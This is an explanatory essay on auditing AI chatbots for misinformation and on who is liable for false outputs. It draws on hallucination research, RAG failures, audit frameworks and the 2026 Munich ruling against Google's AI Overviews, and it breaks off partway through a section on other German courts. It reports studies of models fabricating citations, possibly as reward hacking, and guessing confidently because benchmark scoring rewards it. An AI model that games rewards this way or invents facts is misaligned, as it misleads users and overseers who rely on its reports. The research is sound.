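# Independent auditing of AI outputs for misinformation, and accountability for false information that models produce

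## False outputs, the companies behind them, and audits

Independent auditing of AI outputs for misinformation means that people outside the companies that make chatbots and AI search summaries test them with questions and count how often the answers are false. Accountability for false information concerns who must explain a false answer, correct it and perhaps pay for the damage. The answers come from language models, which are computer systems that learn from very large collections of text to continue a piece of writing word by word. Companies then train these models further to answer questions.

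A false output is an untrue statement of fact by an AI system, whether the model invented it or repeated it from a source. Researchers often call an invented one a "hallucination". Most false outputs are misinformation, which is false information that spreads whether or not anybody intends to deceive. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads on purpose. A single answer can involve both. For example, a person may plant a false article on the web to mislead people, and a chatbot may then repeat its content even though nobody at the company behind the chatbot meant to deceive anyone.

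In an imaginary example, an eye clinic's surgeons tell patients to stay out of swimming pools for four weeks after cataract surgery. A developer, the company that trains a model, has sold access to its model to an integrator, a firm that builds chatbots for other businesses. The integrator has built a chatbot for the clinic, which is the deployer because it has put the chatbot on its website for patients to use. A patient asks the chatbot how soon swimming is safe after the surgery, gets the answer "one week" and goes to the pool on the eighth day.

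### How a false output arises

Nothing on the patient's screen shows where "one week" came from, and the model may have invented it. During pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text, it picks up whatever follows a pattern, such as spelling. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and neither does the number of weeks a particular clinic asks its patients to wait. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining leads to errors on facts like these even if every sentence in the training text is true.

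Their proof turns writing into sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors. Use the model to sort the pile, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors. A model that wrote only true statements would also have to sort well, so a model that sorts badly must write errors:

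error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. For birthdays the middle term is small too, since each person has 364 wrong dates. It follows that, for arbitrary facts, the error rate should be at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays occur only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The rule uses facts that occur once because their number can be used to estimate how many facts the text leaves out, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

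This result applies to models at the end of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to the common view, because a system could answer from a fixed list of known facts and return "I don't know" for everything else. Developers also train their models further, partly to remove errors, so it is harder to explain why models still confidently make things up.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests of language models are marked. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were marked this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's plain-language account of the research, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of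 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, ranks first by accuracy with 24 per cent right, but it got 75 per cent wrong and hardly ever abstained. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on the rest.

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds t. With t at 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses three points, and guessing raises the expected score only above 75 per cent confidence. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of 2025. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the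 two answers inconsistent. This reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have discarded the safeguard.

The argument is convenient for OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked in 2025, because it places much of the remedy with the people who run benchmarks. Developers still choose which scores to train towards. Independent evidence is consistent with the argument but does not settle it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8 per cent before the later stages of training to 56.7 per cent after them, and asking for sources raised the figure sharply in the further-trained versions. But the rise was not concentrated on the questions where fabrication should have earned the most reward, and plain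 instruction-following could also explain the results. Showing that rewards cause fabrication would require changing the rewards during training, which Naboulsi did not do. Some benchmarks have moved in the direction that Kalai and colleagues wanted. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists two, AA-Omniscience and FACTS, whose scoring takes abstention into account.

Suppose the integrator gave the chatbot a search step. The software searches the clinic's documents, copies passages that seem relevant into the model's input and instructs the model to answer from them, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. The chatbot can then wrongly answer "one week" because the search finds the leaflet on laser surgery, where the wait is one week, and misses the leaflet on cataracts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, explains that retrieved passages can also be on the right topic but lack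 the answer, or conflict with each other. The model should then abstain, and *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists failure to do so as a separate error type. Search also doesn't solve the marking problem, since the usual scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

The search may also have worked correctly and found an old cataract leaflet that gave the wait as one week and that the clinic never took down. The chatbot would then have accurately summarized a false source. Integrators can reduce invention by instructing the model to use only the supplied text, but the same instruction makes this kind of error more likely. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with such an instruction received three true but irrelevant passages. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although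 it could answer most of the questions correctly without any passages. It relied on the documents, whatever they contained, instead of what it had learned in training. The questions were about well-known people and things, so the effect may differ for other subjects, and some systems make the opposite error and ignore their documents.

Chatbots can repeat false information from sources that are neither old nor obscure. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye disease called bixonimania and in early 2024 posted two blog entries and two fake research papers about it online. At least one of the papers contained a plain statement that it was made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were presenting the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I.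 Knew It Was Fake*. Some scientists also cited the papers.

Finally, the error may come from the patient's question. "Since I can swim after a week, should I wear goggles?" is a false-premise question, and a chatbot that recommends goggles without correcting the timing confirms the error. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports a test of a small commercial model that runs on the user's own device. On 110 false-premise questions, the model abstained 31 per cent of the time and made up an answer 69 per cent of the time. It wrongly refused fewer than 1 per cent of 150 ordinary questions, so it was not cautious in general. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work in which models agreed with false health claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly.

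### From the developer to the reader

Different people can therefore be at fault in different cases, even when the same two words appear on the screen. None of the four parties in the example had all the relevant information.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often its model fails on general tests, and nothing about this clinic | The training and scoring that make the model guess or accept false premises |
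| Integrator | Which documents the chatbot searches and what instructions the model receives | The search, the instructions, the tests before launch, the records of each answer |
| Clinic (deployer) | The right answer, four weeks | The old leaflet, the range of topics open to the chatbot, the checks on its answers |
| Patient | The answer on the screen, under the clinic's name | Whether to ring the clinic before swimming |

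The clinic knew the fact, the developer had the model, and only the integrator could see how the two were combined. The patient had the least information for checking the answer, and had some reason to trust it because it was on the clinic's own website.

Records of what the search found help to show where a false output arose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule with two checks. If the retrieved passages lack what the answer needed, the failure is in retrieval (the documents or the search). If the passages were adequate but the answer departs from them, the failure is in generation (the model or its instructions). If the passages were adequate and the answer follows them, a person should check whether the test itself is wrong. On 600 simulated wrong answers with known causes, the rule identified the cause 91 per cent of the time. Real failures are likely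 to be messier, and an integrator that kept no records cannot use the rule.

People in the industry describe a similar difficulty. An AI engineer interviewed for *No One to Blame* (2026) found it "difficult to point the finger at someone". The study also warns that users who treat a chatbot as a person may blame the chatbot, which nobody can sanction, instead of the companies.

It also matters whom a falsehood is about. If the chatbot had said that a named surgeon at the clinic had lost her licence, that would be a targeted falsehood, meaning a false output about an identifiable person or company, who can sue. A statement that cataract surgery causes dementia would be a diffuse falsehood, meaning a false output about the world that gives no single person grounds to sue, even if many people read it and put off an operation they need. The swimming advice falls between the two. It isn't about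 anyone in particular, but a patient who follows it and gets an infection has a definite injury and a clinic to complain to. Court cases tend to begin with an identifiable person who has suffered a loss, so most diffuse falsehoods are left to other remedies, such as audits.

### Audits, evaluations, benchmarks and monitoring

People use "audit", "evaluation" and "benchmark" loosely. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats an AI audit as a formal, systematic process that an organisation carries out, and an evaluation as the test within it. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, is one way to run an evaluation. An outside audit is a test of an AI system against stated criteria by a body that neither built nor sells it.

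In the clinic's case, the developer's published SimpleQA score is a benchmark result. It is a fair guide to how the model handles general trivia but has almost no bearing on cataract leaflets. If the integrator tries two hundred patient questions before launch, that is a company's own evaluation. A patients' association might run an outside audit by putting the same hundred aftercare questions to the chatbots of thirty clinics. It would compare each reply with a reference answer, which it treats as true, and publish a fail rate, the share of replies it counts as failures. If the association took its reference answers from old leaflets, it would mark "one week" as correct.

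Monitoring repeats the same kind of test at intervals while the system is in use. The clinic's chatbot can change without any decision by the clinic, for instance when the developer updates its underlying model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks", and they want audit findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

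Brundage and colleagues also define "audit" more strictly for the most advanced developers, reserving the word for outside work with deep access to non-public information. They reason that a company's own tests benefit from inside knowledge but lack credibility because the company has an interest in the result, while outsiders are free of that conflict but usually see too little. By that standard, the patients' association has made a useful assessment but not an audit. An auditor's access level is what it may see, which ranges from public answers only to logs, internal tests and the model itself. The association can establish from public answers that "one week" is false, but it would need the integrator's logs to learn whether the model, the search or the leaflet produced it.

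The proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers developers but not businesses that only deploy other companies' models. They argue that an audit of such a business is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model, and that high-risk uses need their own checks. The clinic example especially supports the second point, since no test of the developer's model could have found an old leaflet on the clinic's website.

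### Accountability and liability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a definition later writers on AI have adopted. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a journalist, a parliament or an audit office. The consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and they only have to be possible. On this view, openness alone is not accountability, because a company can publish a great deal without anyone in particular being able to question it.

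In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the definition to AI and adds a final step, updating the system. Kun argues that accountability is meant to protect users in future, and that punishment is only a means to that end. Kun lists published audits as one way to hold developers to account.

Legal liability is narrower than accountability. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats it as the part of accountability that concerns legal responsibility, with sanctions for misbehaviour. For the clinic, accountability would mean telling the patient what went wrong, removing the leaflet and facing questions from a health regulator, while liability would mean a court order to pay damages for the infection. Either can occur without the other. The clinic's insurer might settle the claim while the leaflet stays online, or a newspaper might embarrass the developer into retraining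 its model even though no reader could have sued.

There are four main positions on what to do. Supporters of outside audits want independent bodies to test what AI systems tell the public and publish the results, because companies have an interest in how their own tests turn out. A second group would hold the AI developer legally liable for false outputs, because it controls how the model behaves. A third would hold the deploying business liable, such as the clinic, because it chose to put the system before its customers and is best placed to know the right answer. Supporters of narrow liability would allow legal claims only in limited cases and expect readers to do more of the checking, because they fear that wider claims would deprive the public of useful answers.

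## The case for outside audits

Supporters of outside audits argue that diffuse falsehoods, such as wrong claims about vaccines, rarely reach a court. People who read them cannot see how often the system is wrong. The company may know, but it chooses which test results to publish. The system's answers can also change after release, so a result from launch day goes out of date. If all of this is right, somebody outside the company has to test the system repeatedly.

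### Falsehoods without a claimant

Two widely reported chatbot errors had very different consequences. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, and a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. In a promotional video, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first images of a planet orbiting another star. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which compares responses to AI incidents, reports no legal consequence for Bard's error.

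Google still responded by announcing a programme for trusted testers and saying it would combine outside feedback with its own tests. A falsehood with no single victim to bring a claim can therefore have consequences if enough people notice it. This one appeared in an advertisement, where anyone could check it, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call the wider problem "careless speech". They mean text that answers a factual question, that an average user would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of several defects. The text may be false, omit vital context, present one school of thought as the whole debate, give no sign of uncertainty, or cite sources that are missing or do not support it. If the eye clinic's chatbot answered that most cataract patients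 can swim within a few weeks, that could be true of patients in general and still be careless speech, because it omits the four-week wait that this clinic's surgeons require.

In December 2023 Wachter and colleagues asked Bing's chatbot why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. Johnson had never been indicted, but the chatbot accepted the premise, invented a political scandal and linked to a real newspaper article about something else. They worry less about blatant errors like this than about subtle ones that only an expert would spot, because subtle errors can accumulate in what a society takes to be true. Their example is the Scots edition of Wikipedia, most of which was written by an American teenager who did not speak Scots and swapped individual words into English sentences. When Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it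 produced accented English. Speakers of Scots may well resent this, but any one of them would find it hard to prove a loss in court.

The evidence for cumulative harm is still thin. One reply does not show where a model picked up its Scots, and Wachter and colleagues accept that nobody can yet give a full account of the collective damage. The gap in the law is easier to document. They searched European Union law, as it stood in 2024, for a duty to tell the truth and found only scattered duties for particular sectors, professions and public institutions. Freedom of expression protects incorrect statements unless they infringe somebody else's rights. Other laws came closer but had limits of their own:

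- The AI Act obliges companies to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. This gives no information about whether the answers are true.
- Product liability rules mainly compensate for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A proposed AI liability directive, which the European Commission later withdrew, would have required a concrete harm.
- The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms and search engines undergo external audits and act against misinformation. Wachter and colleagues concluded that it would not bind a company that only provides a language model, because such a company creates content and does not host it. A model built into a very large search engine could fall within the act.

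In their reading, EU law already required outside audits of the largest services that pass on falsehoods, but not of the companies whose models generate them. The most promising precedent they found was a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice in favor of a claimant, a company chairman whose name Google's autocomplete had paired with "fraud" and "Scientology". The court required Google to act once it knew of the problem, but not to filter suggestions in advance.

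Wachter and colleagues propose a new legal duty to minimise careless speech for providers of general-purpose models, specialised models and commercial products built on them. Providers would have to bring their systems closer to established fact and draw on a representative range of sources. They would also have to report to public institutions and civil society on how they do this, and consult the people affected on contentious subjects. A summary from the University of Oxford (2024) adds practical measures, including openness about training data and limitations, as well as fact-checking and confidence scores within the answers.

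This proposal supports outside audits only indirectly. Wachter and colleagues list auditing among the ways to make models more reliable, but the duty they propose relies largely on companies' own reports, which somebody would still have to check. The lack of a claimant is a reason for someone to act on the public's behalf. A regulator enforcing the duty could do that instead of an auditor, but it would need test results to know when a company had breached the duty.

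### What readers and companies can see

If a chatbot gives false answers to 5 per cent of health questions, a person who asks it twenty has a 36 per cent chance of getting no false answers (0.95 to the power of 20). A person comparing two chatbots, one with an error rate of 5 per cent and the other 10 per cent, would need to ask each about 430 questions, and know the right answer to every one, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test.

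Readers also miss visible errors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators examined answers from several chatbots, and some failed to notice that a chatbot had matched keywords in the question without answering it. The researchers suggest that credible references on a related topic can lead a user to believe false information. The exercise was small, but its results fit Wachter and colleagues' concern about errors that look authoritative.

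Warnings that a chatbot can be wrong do little to help users decide which answers to check, because they apply equally to every answer. The notices that Wachter and colleagues collected in 2023 and 2024 said that ChatGPT, Gemini and Bing could be wrong, but not how often or on what subjects. In its notice for Gemini, Google recommended a feature for double-checking answers, then warned that this feature could also make mistakes.

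Developers can run the 430 questions easily, and they do run large tests, but they may not publish all the results. A developer could run ten tests and publish only the three with the best scores without saying anything false. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) give two more reasons to distrust internal audits. Internal auditors may collude with the people they audit, and managers may ignore findings that threaten the business. They argue that both risks grow when companies face strong competition and the technology improves quickly.

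These general arguments about incentives do not measure how selective AI companies have been. Companies do sometimes publish unflattering figures. OpenAI disclosed o4-mini's high error rate on SimpleQA, although it did so while presenting a newer model that did much better. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the published tests are representative. That is enough to justify outside testing, which is the obvious way to find out.

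Mökander and colleagues also argue that auditing has to continue after release. They distinguish snapshot audits, which happen once or at set intervals, from continuous audits, which follow performance over time. They want every language model to have some continuous auditing, partly because some systems learn from new data while in use. They acknowledge that a model stops learning once its developer freezes it. But a frozen model's answers can still become false when the facts change, for example when a government revises its vaccination schedule, and a chatbot that searches the web depends on pages that other people edit every day. How often an auditor needs to repeat a test therefore depends on the subject. Yearly tests might be enough for answers about medieval history, while answers about voting rules might need weekly tests before an election.

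By this argument, someone other than the company must choose the questions and decide what the public sees, but outsiders need not do all the testing. A law could require each company to run a fixed set of public tests and publish every result, while an outside body repeats a sample of the tests.

### A standard, and bodies to apply it

An auditor needs a rule for what counts as a failure. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposed one. Under this rule, AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. An error that no current system could have recognised would not count. As systems improve, fewer errors are excusable, so the standard becomes stricter without anyone having to rewrite it.

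Evans and colleagues deliberately ask for truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements whatever one believes, rather than honesty, which means saying what one believes, even if it is mistaken. An auditor can judge a model's truthfulness by comparing its statements with the facts, but judging its honesty would require establishing what the model believes, if it believes anything. A rule that required only honesty would also leave a loophole, because a developer could train a model on convenient errors that it would then repeat without being dishonest.

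Truthfulness in this sense doesn't require a system to answer. A chatbot that declined every question would meet the standard but be useless, so an organization applying the standard would need to report refusals as well as falsehoods.

The clinic's chatbot shows how the standard would work. If its search found only the old leaflet, which gave one week, there was little reason to doubt the figure, and the chatbot's answer was false but arguably not negligent. If the search also returned a newer leaflet that said four weeks, a competent system should have detected the conflict. Bixonimania, the fake eye disease, is a clearer case. A system that presented the disease as real after drawing on a paper openly labelled as made up was negligent by any reasonable reading.

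To apply the standard, an auditor needs some idea of what current systems can do. One way to get it is to ask many systems the same question, and an error that only one of them makes is hard to excuse. The comparison works badly when all the systems make the same mistake. An auditor who had compared only the three chatbots that repeated the bixonimania hoax might have concluded that no system could have done better.

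The law deals with human falsehood mainly through rules on defamation, perjury and fraud. Evans and colleagues think that AI systems could meet more precise standards than these. They propose that a certification body test a system before release and decide whether it is truthful enough to deploy. After release, an adjudication body would judge whether particular statements had breached the standards. They also discuss organisations that would test deployed systems and publish the results.

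The functions complement each other. Certification could catch a model that guesses too readily, but it would come too early to find a clinic's outdated leaflet. An adjudicator could rule on the answer "one week", and could hear complaints from people who have lost nothing, which would help with diffuse falsehoods. But its rulings would reveal little about how common such errors are, because people complain only about the errors they notice. Measuring how common they are requires repeated testing with a planned set of questions. Evans and colleagues themselves worry that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truth.

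Later research audits aimed at false outputs are narrower, each covering a single subject. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) put questions about conspiracy theories to seven chatbots, using a method developed to compare how online platforms respond to the same user action. It found substantial differences between the systems and calls such audits "urgently required" on topics well beyond conspiracy theories. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), partly by members of the research group AI Forensics, deals with auditing how chatbots moderate election-related content across languages and interfaces. These projects show that outsiders can test chatbots with public access, but one-off research falls far short of the standing bodies that Evans and colleagues had in mind.

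### Three layers of audit

Mökander and colleagues propose auditing at three layers, because a test at one point in the supply chain can miss faults at another. Governance audits examine the company that develops a model, model audits examine the model before release, and application audits examine the products that other businesses build on it. Each would turn up something different about the clinic's wrong answer.

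| Layer | What the auditor examines | Access needed | What it could reveal about "one week" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility | Staff, internal documents and training data | Whether the developer rewards guessing, and whether anyone there handles reports of errors |
| Model | The model's general abilities and limits | The model and its training data | How often the model invents facts or accepts false premises |
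| Application | The finished chatbot and its effects on users | Often only its inputs and outputs | That the chatbot gives cataract patients the wrong waiting time |

For the model layer, Mökander and colleagues suggest measuring truthfulness with tests such as TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, including health and politics, and gives the whole model a single percentage score. They warn that a high score does not mean the model will be truthful in a specialised field, so this layer alone would not be enough to approve the clinic's chatbot. They also describe model audits as taking place after pretraining, but most of the fabricated citations that Naboulsi found appeared only after later stages of training. An auditor who tested only the pretrained version would have missed them.

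An audit of the application layer is the most likely to find the false answer itself. The auditor should test the real product where possible. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) explains that auditors sometimes build a copy of a chatbot because they can question it faster and more cheaply, but the copy may behave differently. Khan Academy, an education charity, has said that its tutoring chatbot uses a calculator for numerical problems. A copy without the calculator would make arithmetic errors that pupils never see. Similarly, a copy of the clinic's chatbot without its leaflets could not reproduce an error that came from one of them.

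Mökander and colleagues want the findings from each layer of auditing to be used in the others. An application auditor who found the wrong waiting time at several clinics would tell the developer, and a governance auditor would check that the developer had a procedure for acting on it. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits obligatory for developers and use application audits more selectively. They decided against governance audits for businesses that build on other companies' models, because there are too many to audit. This is practical, but it means nobody would examine how the integrator tests its chatbots or whether the clinic removes old leaflets, which are the procedures that failed in the example.

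### Competition and companies' own tests

One objection to outside audits is that companies already have good reason to be accurate, because people stop using a chatbot that misleads them and business customers can move to a rival developer. Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI's newer model made far fewer errors on SimpleQA than o4-mini, and no regulator had ordered the improvement.

Competition works best where customers can see the errors. A programmer finds out quickly when code fails to run, and a large company can test several models before buying one. A patient who reads a plausible but false answer may never learn that it was false, and so has no reason to switch. Economists call such products credence goods, because buyers cannot judge their quality even after using them. Wachter and colleagues cite early evidence that the people who rate answers during training find assertive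 ones more believable, and tend to prefer answers that match their existing views, correct or not. If customers have the same tastes, competition could reward a confident false answer over a hesitant true one. *Truthful AI* also expresses doubt that markets will reliably reward truth.

The usual rankings can also mislead customers who do compare models, since a ranking by accuracy alone put o4-mini ahead of the newer model. Outside audits could improve competition by giving customers a measure of errors that they cannot obtain themselves. The objection is therefore a weak argument against publishing independent results, though it is a good one against assuming that companies are indifferent to truth.

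The other objection is that companies can test their own systems better than any outsider. They have the model, the staff and the records of what people ask, and they can fix faults before release. Mökander and colleagues accept much of this. They call internal audits an essential step in designing models well, and want outside auditors to work with companies because the companies have much of the expertise.

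Yet a company that is able to find a fault may not look for it or act on it. Mökander and colleagues cite a study in which outside researchers found that commercial systems for classifying people's gender from photographs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. After the study was published, all the companies quickly improved their systems, and Mökander and colleagues infer that poor risk management had been the main problem. Companies are unlikely to correct false outputs in general as quickly, because image classifiers are easier to correct than a model's knowledge of the world. But these companies had been able to run the same comparison themselves, and they improved their systems only after somebody else published it.

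Internal tests are probably better than outside audits for improving a model, and audits cannot replace them. But internal tests are much less suited to showing the public how far to trust the model, because a reader who sees only the developer's figures has to trust the developer about which questions it asked, how it marked the answers and what it left out.

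## The case for liability of the AI company

An audit can show how often a chatbot is wrong, but it offers no remedy to a person whom the chatbot has falsely described as a criminal. Supporters of liability argue that the AI company should be liable to that person because it built the system, chose to show its text to the public and earns money from it. The company can also change the model, its search function and its instructions, while the person harmed may never have used the product. A newspaper would be liable for printing the same false statement, and supporters see no reason to excuse a company because its software composed the words.

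The argument is simplest for a developer that runs its own product, because no integrator or deployer stands between it and the reader. Google does this with its chatbot Gemini and with AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results. Such a developer could still argue in its defence that it only passes on what other people have written. Many legal systems are lenient towards businesses that do this, such as search engines, because nobody could check the whole web in advance. Much therefore depends on whether an AI answer counts as the company's own statement or as other people's content in a new format.

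### The searches in Munich

Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a German publishing house with twelve brands. When somebody types its name into Google, autocomplete suggests adding "Betrugsmasche", the German word for a scam. On 20 January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It described the shop as known for dubious business practices, linked it to two other companies and to subscription traps, and accused it of changing its name to avoid being traced. It also included advice for readers, such as rejecting debt collectors' demands by registered letter.

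A second search six days later produced a different overview, which also began with "Yes" and added that customers received unexpected bills for "premium gold packages" after telephone calls that many could not remember. Both overviews cited the same article first, a law firm's warning about another business. The article did not mention the publishing house or its shop. Google's system had apparently treated two unrelated businesses as one.

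The publishing house and a subsidiary complained through a lawyer on 2 February. Google replied by email that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted most of what the publishers wanted on 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26. It issued an interim injunction, a quick order that protects a claimant without a full trial. The injunction prohibited Google from repeating eight statements about the publishing house and seven about the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publishers asked for no damages. German law allows such an order against anyone who causes another's rights to be unlawfully interfered with, whether or not they were careless.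 The court therefore had to decide whether the statements were Google's, but not whether Google should have foreseen them.

### Why the statements were Google's own

German law distinguishes between a search engine that helps users find other people's pages and one that makes the content its own. LG München I put Google's AI overviews in the second category, partly because of how they were written. Unlike a list of links, an overview could answer "Yes" to a question. The overviews also summarised the search results in new words, arranged them under headings that none of the linked pages used, and ended one answer with recommendations. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and in the court's view only Google could influence its algorithms.

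The court gave more weight to the overviews' inclusion of claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the two other companies. A reader who had seen only the links would probably never have found the law firm's article, because it had nothing to do with the publishers. The supposed connection therefore seems to be Google's own statement.

The judges also considered what would happen to the publishers if Google were not responsible. The publishers could not sue the law firm, which had written nothing about them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could leave a damaging statement online whenever it took an investigation to recognise the statement as unlawful. The victim would then have no adequate way to get a court's protection.

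The last two arguments work best for invented statements. If the eye clinic's old leaflet gave the wrong waiting time and an AI Overview repeated it accurately, the claim would have a source, and a person harmed by it could pursue the clinic. Only the argument about wording would remain, but the Munich court was willing to rely on it. Google pointed to customer reviews complaining of poor service and unjustified payment demands, and the court replied that Google had adopted any such claims by formulating them anew. On this reasoning, a company that paraphrases a false source can also be liable, although the argument is weaker than for an invention because the source may have supplied everything that was false.

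### Search results, autocomplete and readers who could check

Google relied on two decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In 2018 that court ruled that a search engine does not have to act until it receives a specific notice of an obvious violation, one that anybody could recognise at first glance. The court reasoned that people could not use the internet sensibly without search engines. It also reasoned that a search engine usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it finds, and so cannot investigate their claims.

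The Munich judges accepted this reasoning for links but found that it did not fit the overviews. People can find their way around the web with links alone, so an overview is convenient but not essential. Google can also check an overview against its source pages without contacting anyone. Here, that would have shown that the law firm's article was about somebody else. Such a check would not detect false claims in the sources, but it could detect many that the model invented, and a company could automate at least part of it.

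The other precedent was the 2013 autocomplete ruling about the company chairman. The Federal Court of Justice treated the suggestions as Google's own content but limited Google's duty to cases it knew about. LG München I saw an important difference in that autocomplete only proposes a question, while an overview answers it. Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but they gave the court no evidence for this.

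Google also argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court accepted that users might be able to check but rejected this as a defence. German press law already protects people against a false headline on a newspaper's front page, even if the article inside corrects it, because some readers see only the headline. An AI overview is likewise complete in itself, and the court found nothing in these two overviews to suggest that they might be unreliable. It added that the function would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

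This is a persuasive answer to Google's argument, because a company that promotes a summary as a way to save time can hardly blame readers for not checking it. The result could differ if a prominent warning accompanied a particular claim, but a general notice that AI makes mistakes is less likely to help the company.

### What Google had to prove

After attributing the overviews to Google, the court examined each statement. German law protects opinions, even unfounded ones, more strongly than factual claims. But anyone who makes a factual claim that damages a reputation has to show that it is true. This rule matters a great deal for AI companies because a model can produce an accusation that no one at the company has evidence for.

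| Statement about the publishers | Fact or opinion | Result and main reason |
|---|---|---|
| They are known for scams or dubious practices | Opinion | Prohibited, because it rested on a false connection with other companies |
| They are connected with two other companies | Fact | Prohibited, because a sworn statement denied it and Google offered no substantial reply |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Prohibited, because the customer reviews complained about service and not about unknowing subscriptions |
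| They bill customers after calls that never took place (publishing house only) | Fact | Prohibited, because it came from the article about another business |
| They demand payment twice, change names, withhold digital content and ignore enquiries | Fact | Prohibited, because Google had only unverified reviews to support it |
| They work with a certain debt collector | Fact | Allowed, because it was not damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers did not disprove it |
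| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | Opinion | Allowed, because the court found it in neither overview |

The court gave Google's interest in free expression less weight than it would have given a person's. An algorithm, rather than anyone at Google, had produced the opinion that the publishers were dishonest, and the court regarded the service mainly as a commercial activity.

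The last row of the table is puzzling. The court held that the statement was at most a conclusion readers might draw for themselves. But the first overview, which LG München I reproduces in its judgment, ends by warning of a known scam that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and collects debts. This wording is almost the same as in the publishers' application. It describes the "scam" and not the company directly, which might explain the decision, but the judges did not give that reason.

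### Notice and the appeal

The judges did not decide whether Google is responsible as soon as a false overview appears or only after somebody complains. They did not need to, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. They thought a duty to check might begin with a complaint, but they refused to limit that duty to obvious violations.

Whether liability depends on notice remains open, and this could matter more than the rest of the judgment. If notice is required, a company faces no consequences for a falsehood until the victim finds it, and victims often cannot see what a chatbot tells other people. Liability without notice would give the company a reason to check before anyone complains. The law firm Grünecker's comparison *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that the duty to check after a complaint may affect search companies more than the question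 of whose content an overview is.

By the hearing in April, the same search produced new overviews with a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business. Google attributed the change to machine learning and argued that the danger had passed. The court disagreed because Google had not formally promised to refrain from the statements and could not rule out that they would reappear. Still, the new text suggests that a company can correct a specific confusion once it knows about it.

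According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, a Google spokesperson said the company planned to appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the way AI Overviews work in general. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported the same plan on 15 June. A higher regional court could still overturn the injunction. German interim cases cannot go on to the Federal Court of Justice, so that court could reconsider its precedents only in ordinary proceedings, which usually take years.

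### Other German courts

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) took a very different view of AI answers. A perfume company had objected to AI Overviews that listed cheap imitations of its brands, and the court rejected its claims under trademark and competition law. It held that an ordinary user recognises an AI Overview as a new format for search results, and that Google neither adopts the content nor steers it. The content depends on what other people have published and how well that matches the question.

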